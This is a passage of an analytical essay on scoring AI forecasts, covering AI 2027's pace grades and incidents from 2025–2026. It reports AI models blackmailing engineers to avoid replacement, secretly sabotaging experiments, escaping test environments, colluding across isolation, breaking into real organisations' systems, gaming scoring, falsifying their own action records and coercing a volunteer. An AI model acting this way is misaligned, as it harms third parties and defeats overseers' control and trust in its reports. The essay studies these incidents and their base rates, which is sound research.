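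Jonny Spicer, an outside reader, graded the predictions for 2022 to 2024 in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). His yearly figures add up to 35 predictions, with 19 totally correct, nine ambiguous or partly correct, and seven wrong. (The totals he printed for the last two groups are each one too low.) The totally correct share fell from seven out of nine for 2022 to seven out of 16 for 2024. He had the impression that the technical predictions had done better than those about society.

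Spicer also rated each prediction's difficulty, because a simple count treats easy and hard predictions alike. His scale ran from 1, for something people already knew, to 5, for something no trend pointed to. Every prediction he marked wrong had a difficulty of at least 3. But he spent only about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition. One of the hits that impressed him most was the prediction that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models. Collier counted it as a miss because some bigger models did appear, and Kokotajlo, who had never specified how much bigger "substantially" meant, agreed with her.

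The essay's record is impressive, but people still discuss it largely because it did well. Other forecasts from 2021 may have been just as detailed but badly wrong, and few people would reread them now. A fairer test would follow a set of scenarios collected in advance. Kokotajlo had hoped to build such a collection and invited others to contribute.

### How likely the authors thought their timeline was

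Kokotajlo later worked at OpenAI, left in 2024, and founded the AI Futures Project to write a sequel. His co-authors included Eli Lifland, a forecaster with an outstanding record, and the blogger Scott Alexander. AI 2027 follows an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to greatly speed up AI research, and AI far more capable than any human follows within about a year. China steals OpenBrain's best model, both countries neglect safety to win, and AI with the wrong goals could turn on humanity as early as 2030.

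The website's summary, which Manuel copied onto the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the scenario "our best guess". Alexander was more cautious in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten. He said Kokotajlo's median date had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, and the rest of the team had later medians. They kept the story in 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning roughly a one-in-five chance that things would go at least that fast.

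The most likely year can come well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in each of the next two years, and 40% spread thinly over later years or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the forecaster thinks there's an 80% chance the event won't happen that year. The median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50%.

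AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says newspapers compared the old most likely year with a new median, and wrongly implied that the team had been confident about 2027. Kokotajlo's median for AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all mental work did move later, from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. Measuring the change from 2027 instead of 2028 overstates it by a year.

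The details of the story were much less likely than its dates. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland said the team tried to choose the most likely answer to the big questions, such as whether the AI would have the wrong goals, but then had to fill in specifics they knew were unlikely, including what those goals would be. With so many unlikely details, the complete story had almost no chance of coming true.

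### Grading a story by its speed

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures how fast progress was relative to the scenario, rather than whether the scenario came true. It gives each measurable prediction a pace multiplier. A pace of 1 means that progress matched the scenario, 2 means it was twice as fast, and 0.5 means it was half as fast.

OpenAI's valuation makes a simple example. It was $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the story, AI companies reach $500 billion in June, about two and a half months later. OpenAI got there by October, after about six months. Dividing the time in the story by the real time gives

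2.5 / 6 = 0.42,

close to the 0.44 that the team calculated.

The team had 15 such predictions, seven of them about computing power. They averaged the predictions within each category and then combined the categories, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the method, and summarised this as roughly 65%. Weighting all 15 equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The results differ because computing power was mostly on pace and made up almost half the list. Invented figures can show the effect. Suppose the seven predictions about computing power have a pace of 0.95, and four other categories contain two predictions each, with an average pace of 0.575. The mean of the 15 predictions is

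(7 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.575) / 15 = 0.75.

The mean of the five categories is

(0.95 + 4 × 0.575) / 5 = 0.65.

The team preferred the category average because they were less uncertain about how much computing power companies would have than about what AI could do with it. That is a good reason, and the choice lowered their own scenario's grade. But it also gave a category such as their rough estimate of how much AI speeds up research as much weight as all seven predictions about computing power combined.

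In the story, AI goes from fully automating programming to far surpassing humans over the course of 2027. The end of 2027 was about 33 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, reaching that point would take about 51 months (33 / 0.65), until mid-2029. The same calculation puts the start of the period in late 2027. The team expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they adjusted the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

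This method gives a forecaster more information about timing than a list of passes and fails. It's also more forgiving, because an event that comes four months late only lowers the multiplier, whereas a prediction with a deadline would fail. The conversion to dates assumes the world is following the story's path at a steady speed. If AI stopped improving in 2027, a forecaster couldn't have predicted that from a 2025 multiplier.

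### Why the measures disagree

The average combines some very different results:

| Prediction | In the story | In reality | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | – |
| Length of programming task AI can do | – | – | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion | about 1.16 |
| $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | by October 2025 | 0.44 |
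| Speed-up of AI research | – | – | 0.17 |

SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI can fix real faults in software. The best score was 72% when the team made their prediction. They expected it to rise by 13 percentage points, but it rose by 2.5. Forecasters in a separate survey also overestimated progress on this test, though by less.

The programming tasks in the second row come from METR, which measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person and estimates the length AI can complete 80% of the time. There are two multipliers because one curve in the team's published graph of the expected trend mistakenly didn't match their model. Progress was slightly ahead of a correct curve for the AI 2027 timeline, at 1.04, but well behind the published curve, at 0.66. The team reported both figures, but naming one official number in advance would have avoided the need to choose between them after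 seeing the results.

Kokotajlo and Lifland explained two of the other figures in replies to a review on the blog Second Thoughts. The reviewer had cited a pace of 80% for revenue, but Lifland pointed out that 80% was the average for revenue and valuation. If valuation was at 44%, revenue must have been at about 116%. Both measures depend on OpenAI's success, but investors' opinions and customers' payments don't have to rise together.

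The 17% for research speed-up is the most misleading figure. In early 2026 the team decided that AI had been helping researchers less in April 2025 than they had thought at the time. In an invented example, the scenario has AI making research 30% faster at the start of the year and 50% faster by the end, but the team later concludes that the true figures were 13% and 33%. The gain was 20 percentage points, exactly as predicted. Measured from the original 30%, though, it was only three of the predicted 20 points, a pace of 0.15. A single multiplier can't show whether the scenario was wrong about the starting level or the rate of improvement.

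This figure also has the weakest evidence. Lifland called it an educated guess because nobody can observe it directly. A METR trial had found that experienced programmers took longer when allowed to use early-2025 AI tools, while Anthropic's staff typically estimated that AI doubled their programming speed. Yet the later part of AI 2027 depends more on this figure than on any company's revenue.

### New grades and new dates in 2026

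In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the authors' forecasts earlier again. They were forecasting when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New programming agents had impressed them, and they now estimated that the length of task AI could do was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half.

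By August the AI Futures Project put the pace of progress at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's. The change partly reflected a new method. The project dropped old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores and the late-2025 figures for computing power, and estimated research speed-up separately for public AI systems and those that companies use internally. Dropping old predictions makes sense for estimating the current pace, but applying both methods to the same data would have shown how much progress had sped up.

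They described public awareness of AI as their biggest numerical error. The survey they had chosen showed no progress, but AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier, so they wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. They may be right, though it's much easier to notice a measure's flaws after a bad result. They found the story's section on early 2026, about automated programming, very accurate. The events of the next section, in which China's government brings its AI companies together and concentrates on getting computing power, had mostly not happened.

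Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace would put the programming milestone in mid-2027, and 60% would put it in early 2028. Kokotajlo mostly followed the team's separate forecasting model, and moved his forecast only one month earlier because of the 75% figure.

### The Grok episode

AI 2027 also predicts how AI will misbehave. In its version of late 2025, OpenBrain's model flatters researchers and lies in a few staged demonstrations. But everyday use no longer produces incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. AI 2027 notes in a footnote that the earlier incidents were interesting because users didn't seem to have encouraged them. People could still get AI to say all sorts of things if they tried.

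In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" on X. The AI Futures Project accepted that this was as extreme as the earlier incidents and listed it as a potential counterexample. But the behaviour was partly a response to users and partly Grok's own, so the team weren't sure how far it counted and didn't give the prediction a clear grade.

Revenue was easier to grade because sales are a number, and anyone can check that $20 billion is more than $18 billion. Grading the prediction about incidents requires judging how extreme an incident was and how much a user contributed to it. The footnote separates prompted from unprompted behaviour, but Grok's behaviour was a mixture of the two. The prediction also says that something won't happen, so a single counterexample refutes it, and it can't be given a pace such as 0.65. The headline grade therefore doesn't measure whether AI 2027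 was right about this kind of failure.

They could have made the prediction easier to grade with a rule such as:

*By the end of 2025, no chatbot from a list of ten companies will threaten a user or praise mass murder in a conversation that at least two of three outside judges, after reading all of it, consider unprovoked.*

The judges might still have disagreed about Grok, but two votes would have settled the question. The authors would also have needed to give a probability, since a 60% chance of "no incidents" is a very different forecast from a 95% chance.

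Predictions about dangerous capabilities were vague in another way. In the story, OpenBrain's model "could offer substantial help to terrorists designing bioweapons". The team judged this on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised the danger ratings for their own models. Those ratings reflect what the companies think their models might enable. In the laboratory trial that summer, beginners with AI did no better at the core tasks than those without it. The prediction is compatible with both the higher ratings and the trial result, because "could" doesn't specify whom the model would help or by how much.

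Kokotajlo's 2021 essay did better on a related point. He predicted that in 2025 researchers would set up artificial situations in which some AI systems chose to "kill all humans", and that few people would be shocked, because other artificial situations would produce the opposite result. Collier thought arguments of this kind were common in 2025.

### Does writing a story improve a forecast?

Kokotajlo told Collier that a whole story is far less likely to be true than a few specific claims, and that he sees stories as a complement to ordinary forecasts. He thinks their main advantage is that they make people work out how one event would lead to the next. A writer may find a gap that can't be filled, or discover that a crazy-sounding outcome follows from a series of reasonable steps. He thought to ask what chatbots would learn to say about their own feelings only when he reached that part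 of the essay.

Stories also give critics something specific to check. In 2021 he expected people to play video games with their AI assistants. He later realised that processing the images would be very expensive and earn companies little, and that he should have done a rough calculation. If he had predicted only "popular AI assistants", he might never have noticed the mistake.

Explaining an outcome can itself raise people's confidence in it, as in the experiments that Koehler reviewed. Someone who writes a story about an AI takeover and finds that every step makes sense may have learnt something, or may only have persuaded themselves. Writers could test this by estimating the probability of the ending before and after writing, then doing the same for an equally detailed story with a different ending. If each story makes its own ending seem more likely, the effect comes from the writing.

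Lunt (2025), in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, argued that precise detail had made guesswork look rigorous. AI 2027 came with 193 pages of supporting research, which he admitted he hadn't read in full. He looked closely at one step, from AI that programs better than people to AI that does research better than people. The authors had listed four possibilities, with probabilities of 15%, 25%, 30% and 30%, and guessed that they would take human programmers zero, two, five and five years of work. The average is

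0.25 × 2 + 0.30 × 5 + 0.30 × 5 = 3.5 years.

Lunt asked why the last two should take five years rather than a month or a thousand years. If they took ten, the average would be 6.5. The calculation is correct, but it can't be more reliable than the guesses behind it. The authors had openly said they were highly uncertain, though Lunt thought few readers would get that impression from such an elaborate document.

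It also matters that the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario. The team chose which sentences to treat as predictions, how to measure them and how to combine the results. They published their spreadsheet, reported figures they disagreed with and gave themselves a fairly low grade, so there's little sign that they were trying to look good. But people who write a vague sentence know what they meant, so it can seem clearer to them than it is. In the story, AI companies "frequently" update their models. One reader took this to mean retraining every day or week on the latest news. One of the authors replied on the AI Futures Project blog that the story doesn't include that kind of continual learning until early 2027.

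Outside graders help only if they're independent. Spicer changed several of his marks for the 2021 essay after showing them to Lifland, who was by then Kokotajlo's colleague. A stricter procedure would have two strangers grade the predictions separately, without discussing them with the authors, and publish how often they disagreed.

### A critic's rival predictions

In 2021 Kokotajlo challenged anyone who criticised his essay with hindsight to produce an equally detailed forecast they had written that same year. The challenge isn't quite fair to people who think nobody can predict so much detail, but Lunt did something close to what it asked for in response to AI 2027. He predicted that by the end of 2027 AI wouldn't outperform most programmers or AI researchers, useful humanoid robots wouldn't exist outside demonstrations, and most people would agree that language models were reaching a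 plateau. He also expected the market for AI companions to at least double.

Some of these predictions are as hard to grade as anything in AI 2027. Whether "nothing particularly scary happens" holds true depends on who is judging, and the AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 already make it doubtful. Lunt gave no probabilities either, so readers can't tell which predictions he was surest about.

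Many of his predictions also do little to separate him from the people he was criticising. Suppose he gives a 2% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, and someone who takes AI 2027 seriously gives 30%. (Both numbers are invented.) If it doesn't happen, that outcome had a 98% chance on his view and a 70% chance on the other. A reader who had thought both views equally credible should then give Lunt's a probability of

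0.98 / (0.98 + 0.70) = 0.58.

A quiet end to 2027 would therefore be only mild evidence against the authors' view. If full automation happened instead, the probability of Lunt's view would fall to about 6%.

The early chapters of AI 2027 have a similar problem. A reader of Second Thoughts objected that the scenario is two stories, ordinary progress until early 2027 and then a sudden leap, and that getting the first right doesn't imply the second will happen. Lifland thought there would be evidence about the leap beforehand, but that people would have to interpret it carefully.

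How much AI speeds up programming would be a better test, because the two sides already disagree about it. In 2025 Lunt put his own gain at less than 25% and thought people who claimed more were basically mistaken. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's median estimate for programmers at AI companies was a doubling of speed. A later METR study had found gains of 4% to 20%, but METR thought these were too low, because programmers who found AI most useful were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. A trial that solved this recruitment problem could show whether Lunt or Kokotajlo was closer well before the end of 2027.

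## AI agents acting without authorisation in 2025 and 2026

Forecasters can also dismiss a scenario too quickly because it sounds like science fiction. That was an easy reaction in the summer of 2025 to headlines about AI models that blackmailed engineers to avoid being switched off. The blackmail had happened only in staged tests. A year later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, although nobody had told them to. (An AI agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself, using software tools such as a web browser.)

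### The blackmail test and its critics

The best-known staged test was Anthropic's study of what it called agentic misalignment. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company tested 16 models from several developers. In one scenario, a model working at a fictional company learnt from company emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%.

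Anthropic said it had deliberately forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and that real work usually offers other options. It still thought that such similar results across different companies' models pointed to a fundamental risk.

The 96% is the rate of blackmail once this situation has arisen, much as a premortem starts from the assumption that the plan has failed. The test provides no evidence about how often AI agents will face such a situation. If one office task in ten million resembled the test (an invented figure), the chance of blackmail per task would also be about one in ten million.

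Researchers at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, had a broader objection. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), compared these studies with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe delighted her trainers by signing "water bird" when she saw a swan, but researchers at the time didn't consider how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim's trainers had been prompting him without realising it.

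Summerfield and colleagues thought research on AI scheming also relied too much on anecdotes and too little on control conditions. In one experiment they describe, the researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and found that it sometimes disabled a means of oversight to do so. A control would be the same test without that instruction. They asked for better experiments because they took the risk seriously, and they listed several reasons why AI systems might come to scheme. Edwards (2025) was more dismissive in *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?*, describing the behaviour as "design flaws dressed up as intentional guile".

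In a reply to *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a defence of Anthropic's tests, one reader suggested measuring how strongly a prompt pushes a model to act on its own. Researchers could then compare their test prompts with the ones businesses use.

These criticisms are good reasons not to treat 96% as the rate in ordinary use, but they don't show that the ordinary rate is low. A staged test can show that a behaviour is plausible, which is the first stage in Goldstein and Sastry's framework for misuse. Someone who dismisses the behaviour because the test was contrived is also guessing how often it happens.

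*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a sequel by some of the same researchers, reported its frequencies more carefully. In one scenario, an AI agent working on a fictional research project objects to an experiment and loses the argument. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one. The other ten models never did so in their combined 200 runs, though many openly interfered.

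Twenty runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs, but too few to measure its rate precisely. A model that never misbehaves in 20 runs could still have a true rate as high as 16%, by the method the researchers used for their error bars. They had also refined the scenario mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a different scenario might have led a different model to misbehave. Gemini wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight, which is too few runs to show whether the suspicion affected its behaviour.

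### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it didn't know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI had been testing how well several models could attack software. It reported that the models were running with reduced safeguards, and that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible for the attack. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant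 to keep apart, had discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their tasks were scored. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a program, but some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they expected the scoring system to check their methods and reject answers obtained by cheating. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without the attack.

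The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but they joined in because they expected it to help the group. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents also falsified parts of the record of their own actions. The cases the investigators found were small trials, and the agents said they aimed to fool the scoring system, not people. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

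The investigators answered seven questions that they had agreed on with OpenAI. They didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They had over a thousand very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable.

### Other companies check their records

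After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access. This was untrue because Anthropic and the company that provided the tests had misunderstood each other about the network.

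The three models involved behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself otherwise, and its malicious code ran on 15 real systems. The newest model, which Anthropic hadn't released, stopped. Anthropic hopes this means newer models behave better, but acknowledges that three isolated incidents can't show it.

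According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in one of its tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in late July. In the most serious sequence, an agent invented several identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm but thought the agents had come close to succeeding in several cases.

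OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI made their disclosures within about two weeks of each other, but some of the behaviour began well before July. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, and the two victims it had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. The number of incidents reported per month therefore depends heavily on how hard people look, and a base rate taken from public reports before July 2026 would have been too low.

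### How to state a propensity

AISI published enough detail to calculate a rate. It ran its test 122 times with seven models and found unsanctioned actions in 10 runs (8%). The last column of this table shows the 95% confidence interval for each rate, assuming the runs were independent.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
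| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5–14% |

The overall 8% is partly so high because AISI ran Mythos 5 more than any other model. Weighting the seven models equally would give an average of about 3.4%.

The uncertainty is wider than the intervals show because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, as well as accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions AISI counted came from a single agent's sustained effort.

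A rate like this is useful only together with its conditions. A full statement might be:

*In 122 runs of two difficult hacking exercises in July 2026, agents with open internet access, and without their developers' misuse filters, took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 8% of runs.*

Each condition probably raised the rate. Most people use AI agents for ordinary work, with the filters on. AISI had also set up some tasks wrongly, so that going beyond the exercise seemed to the agent the only way to succeed, and hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. The institute says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings, so the 8% is not an estimate of the chance that an office assistant will act without authorisation.

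Anthropic's review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or one in 23,500. That rate is about 1,900 times lower than AISI's, which shows how much the conditions matter. But Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, while AISI counted any unsanctioned action, and the most serious attempts by AISI's agents failed. Anthropic's total also includes every run in which a model could have reached the internet, and in many of those it may have had no opportunity to break in or no reason to look for one.

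The Hugging Face attack also produces two very different participation rates. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of the total. The first rate estimates how likely an agent is to join in once it has met others that are breaking the rules, while the second also counts agents that never met any.

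### Rare behaviour in many runs

Rare behaviour adds up over many runs, just as the hospital's many unlikely routes to harm do. If the behaviour has a 1% chance of occurring in each run, the chance of at least one case in 100 independent runs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63. The next table shows how many runs make at least one case as likely as not, and how many make it nearly certain.

| Chance per run | Runs for a 50% chance | Runs for a 95% chance |
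|---|---|---|
| 8% | 9 | 36 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 23,500 | about 16,300 | about 70,400 |

A developer that tests a model 200 times and sees no misbehaviour can be fairly confident that the rate under those conditions is below about 2%. If customers then run the model a million times in similar conditions, a rate of 0.1% would mean about a thousand cases. A few hundred clean runs can't rule out that rate. The developer would need about 3,000 to be 95% confident that the true rate is lower.

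This arithmetic fails when agents influence one another. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 1% chance of joining an attack. If they act independently, about ten will join, and at least one almost certainly will. If they all copy the first one to find a way in, there might be a 99% chance that none attack and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The expected number of attackers is ten in both cases. Months without an incident would be good evidence against the first pattern but hardly any against the second. What happened at OpenAI was closer to the second pattern.

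### Few forecasts to score

It is hard to find a forecast from before July 2026 that gave both a probability and a deadline for an AI agent breaking into another organisation on its own initiative. AI 2027 made predictions about misbehaviour but didn't give them probabilities. Anthropic warned in a 2025 study of what agents might do, and Summerfield and colleagues argued that scheming was possible in theory. Nobody can score these statements, so nobody can tell from them who was well calibrated.

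Some of the most important forecasts were never written down. AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it didn't anticipate that they would use that access against real people. The decision was in effect a forecast that harm was unlikely. The risk had seemed acceptable with earlier models, but AISI says it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

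Writing down even a low number might have helped. If the team had put the chance of an unsanctioned action at only 1% per run, 122 independent runs would have implied

1 − 0.99¹²² = 0.71,

or a 71% chance of at least one. That would have been a strong argument for watching the agents as they worked. AISI noticed the problem only when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic.

A forecast that someone could have scored might have read:

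*By the end of 2026, a company or government agency will confirm that an AI agent broke into another organisation's systems without any person telling it to.*

The Hugging Face attack would settle this as true, but AISI's incident alone probably wouldn't, since the most serious attempts failed. Anthropic's cases are harder to judge because people had told Claude to break into a system, but they meant a simulated one. The resolution criteria would need to specify whether an attack on the wrong target counts.

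### Vindication or faulty tests

By August 2026, people who had taken the blackmail tests seriously could reasonably claim that they had been right. Agents had deceived real people, broken rules together and falsified records. AISI wrote that goal-directed deception of this kind had until recently been "largely theoretical". Lynch and colleagues describe a real case of attempted coercion, in which an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, to pressure him into changing his mind.

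However, the famous test of 2025 was about a model that tried to avoid being replaced, while the agents of July 2026 were trying to complete or pass a test. AI agents did do harm that nobody authorised, as in the broad scenario, but they were pursuing a different goal. A less famous study, mentioned by Summerfield and colleagues, would have been a better guide. In it, AI agents played chess against a much stronger program and occasionally altered the board in their own favour, especially when told that they couldn't win by normal play. OpenAI's agents also faced goals they couldn't reach honestly. Researchers had documented many such shortcuts, so a forecaster could have used them as a reference class without imagining anything exotic.

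The other reading is that these were ordinary failures of testing. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that AISI's agents attacked real targets when they had open internet access and no filters. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. Anthropic judged its own incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure" (the harness is the software that runs a model through a test) than a failure of the model's values. Anthropic had an interest in that verdict, because a network setting is easier to fix than a model's behaviour.

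This explanation best fits how Anthropic's incidents began. A human tester who had been told that the network was sealed might also have attacked a real company by mistake. But most human testers would have stopped once they realised the company was real, and Claude Opus 4.7 didn't. Faulty instructions don't fully explain AISI's results either, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. The explanation is weakest for OpenAI, whose agents got out of an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw.

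An incident needs both an opening and an agent that uses it. If one test in 50 has an unnoticed opening, and agents use one opening in ten, then 0.2% of tests lead to an incident, and halving either rate halves that figure. Stories about scheming machines draw attention to whether agents will use an opening, but whether one exists depends on dull matters such as whether two companies understand a network setting the same way, which people might well have raised in a premortem.

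If the incidents were mainly due to careless set-up, solvable tasks and clear limits should nearly eliminate the behaviour, whereas much of it should remain if the models' propensities matter more. Researchers could test this on a sealed network by changing one condition at a time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in its rate from 8% to 2%, they would need about 200 runs with clear limits and another 200 without, compared with the 122 that AISI ran in total. They would also have to keep the runs separate, so that no agent could leave instructions for the next.

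## Recording and scoring one's own failure scenarios

Hardly anyone had put a probability and a deadline on the agent break-ins of 2026 before they happened, so there was little to score afterwards. People can avoid this by keeping written scenario records. Each record covers one failure scenario and lists the event, a deadline, a probability, the reasons for that probability, and the criteria for deciding whether the event happened. Three public collections of AI forecasts show why each part matters.

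### Predictions without probabilities

The yearly State of AI Report (2026) ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the following edition. Of the 69 predictions graded since 2018, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The success rate is 48%, or 57% if a partly right prediction counts as half a hit.

Neither figure shows whether the writers were well calibrated, because they gave no probabilities. A 48% success rate is excellent if they thought each prediction had about a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if they were 80% sure of each. They point out that most of the events were unusual, and that they could have scored well by predicting that nothing unusual would happen. Counting hits can make good forecasts of unusual events look bad. If a forecaster gives ten such events a 20% chance each and two happen, the forecaster has done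 well, but a scorecard like this one would show two hits and eight misses.

The middle grade leaves a lot of room for judgement. Of the ten predictions from 2025, the writers counted two as hits, five as partly right and three as misses, so the success rate for that year is anywhere from 20% to 70%, depending on how the partly right ones are counted. They publish a reason for every grade, which lets readers see that some grades were generous. In 2018 they predicted that a major research institution would stop publishing key work because of geopolitical concerns. They counted this as a hit partly because OpenAI held back GPT-2, but OpenAI did so for fear of misuse. They also promise never to edit a prediction after publication, yet they note in their scorecard that they broadened one about AI chip companies in the 2024 edition.

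The writers think their misses were more about timing than direction. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China within a year. It didn't, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. Giving probabilities for two or three deadlines would have separated errors of timing from errors of direction, both here and in OpenAI's list of misuses.

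State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes one failure scenario in which an AI-led cyberattack steals a leading company's model, and another in which an agent copies itself out of its environment and keeps running after someone shuts down the original. Readers can't tell whether the writers think these are more likely than not, or one-in-ten risks that deserve attention. Another prediction reads, in full, "AGI 2027." Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many competing definitions, and the prediction doesn't include one.

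### Ranges too narrow to be right

In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) invited visitors to his website to answer about 30 questions, on subjects from laundry robots to AI-caused catastrophes. People gave a probability for half the questions and, for the rest, a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. He also offered to email people their own forecasts every January until 2030 so that they wouldn't forget them.

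Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, found signs of overconfidence in people's forecasts less than three months after he posted the questions, although the first ones don't resolve until 2027. For one question, people gave a range for the share of human competitors that the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. Their ranges were so narrow and so scattered that no possible answer would fall inside more than half of them.

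In an invented example, half of a group answers "60% to 75%" and the other half answers "85% to 95%". The two ranges don't overlap, so at most half the group can be right, and nobody is if the truth is 80%. A well-calibrated group would have the answer inside about 90% of its ranges on average.

According to Carlini, people were overconfident on every question, whether they expected a great deal from AI or very little. His method can't show which individuals were overconfident, since the people who said "85% to 95%" may have had good reasons. Anyone could have avoided being wrong by answering "0% to 100%", but that answer is useless, so a range has to be judged on its width as well as on whether it contains the truth.

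### The AI Digest survey

A survey of AI progress in 2025 has both numerical forecasts and known results. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe how AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, collected answers from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute, later published the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project:

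| Question | Level when people forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
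| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Most of the forecasters were alarmed about AI, but their forecasts were not consistently too high. Half expected machines that could do every job better than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad. The forecasters were almost exactly right about two tests, too high on one and too low on two. They expected about half the revenue that the companies earned, and three times as much public concern as there was.

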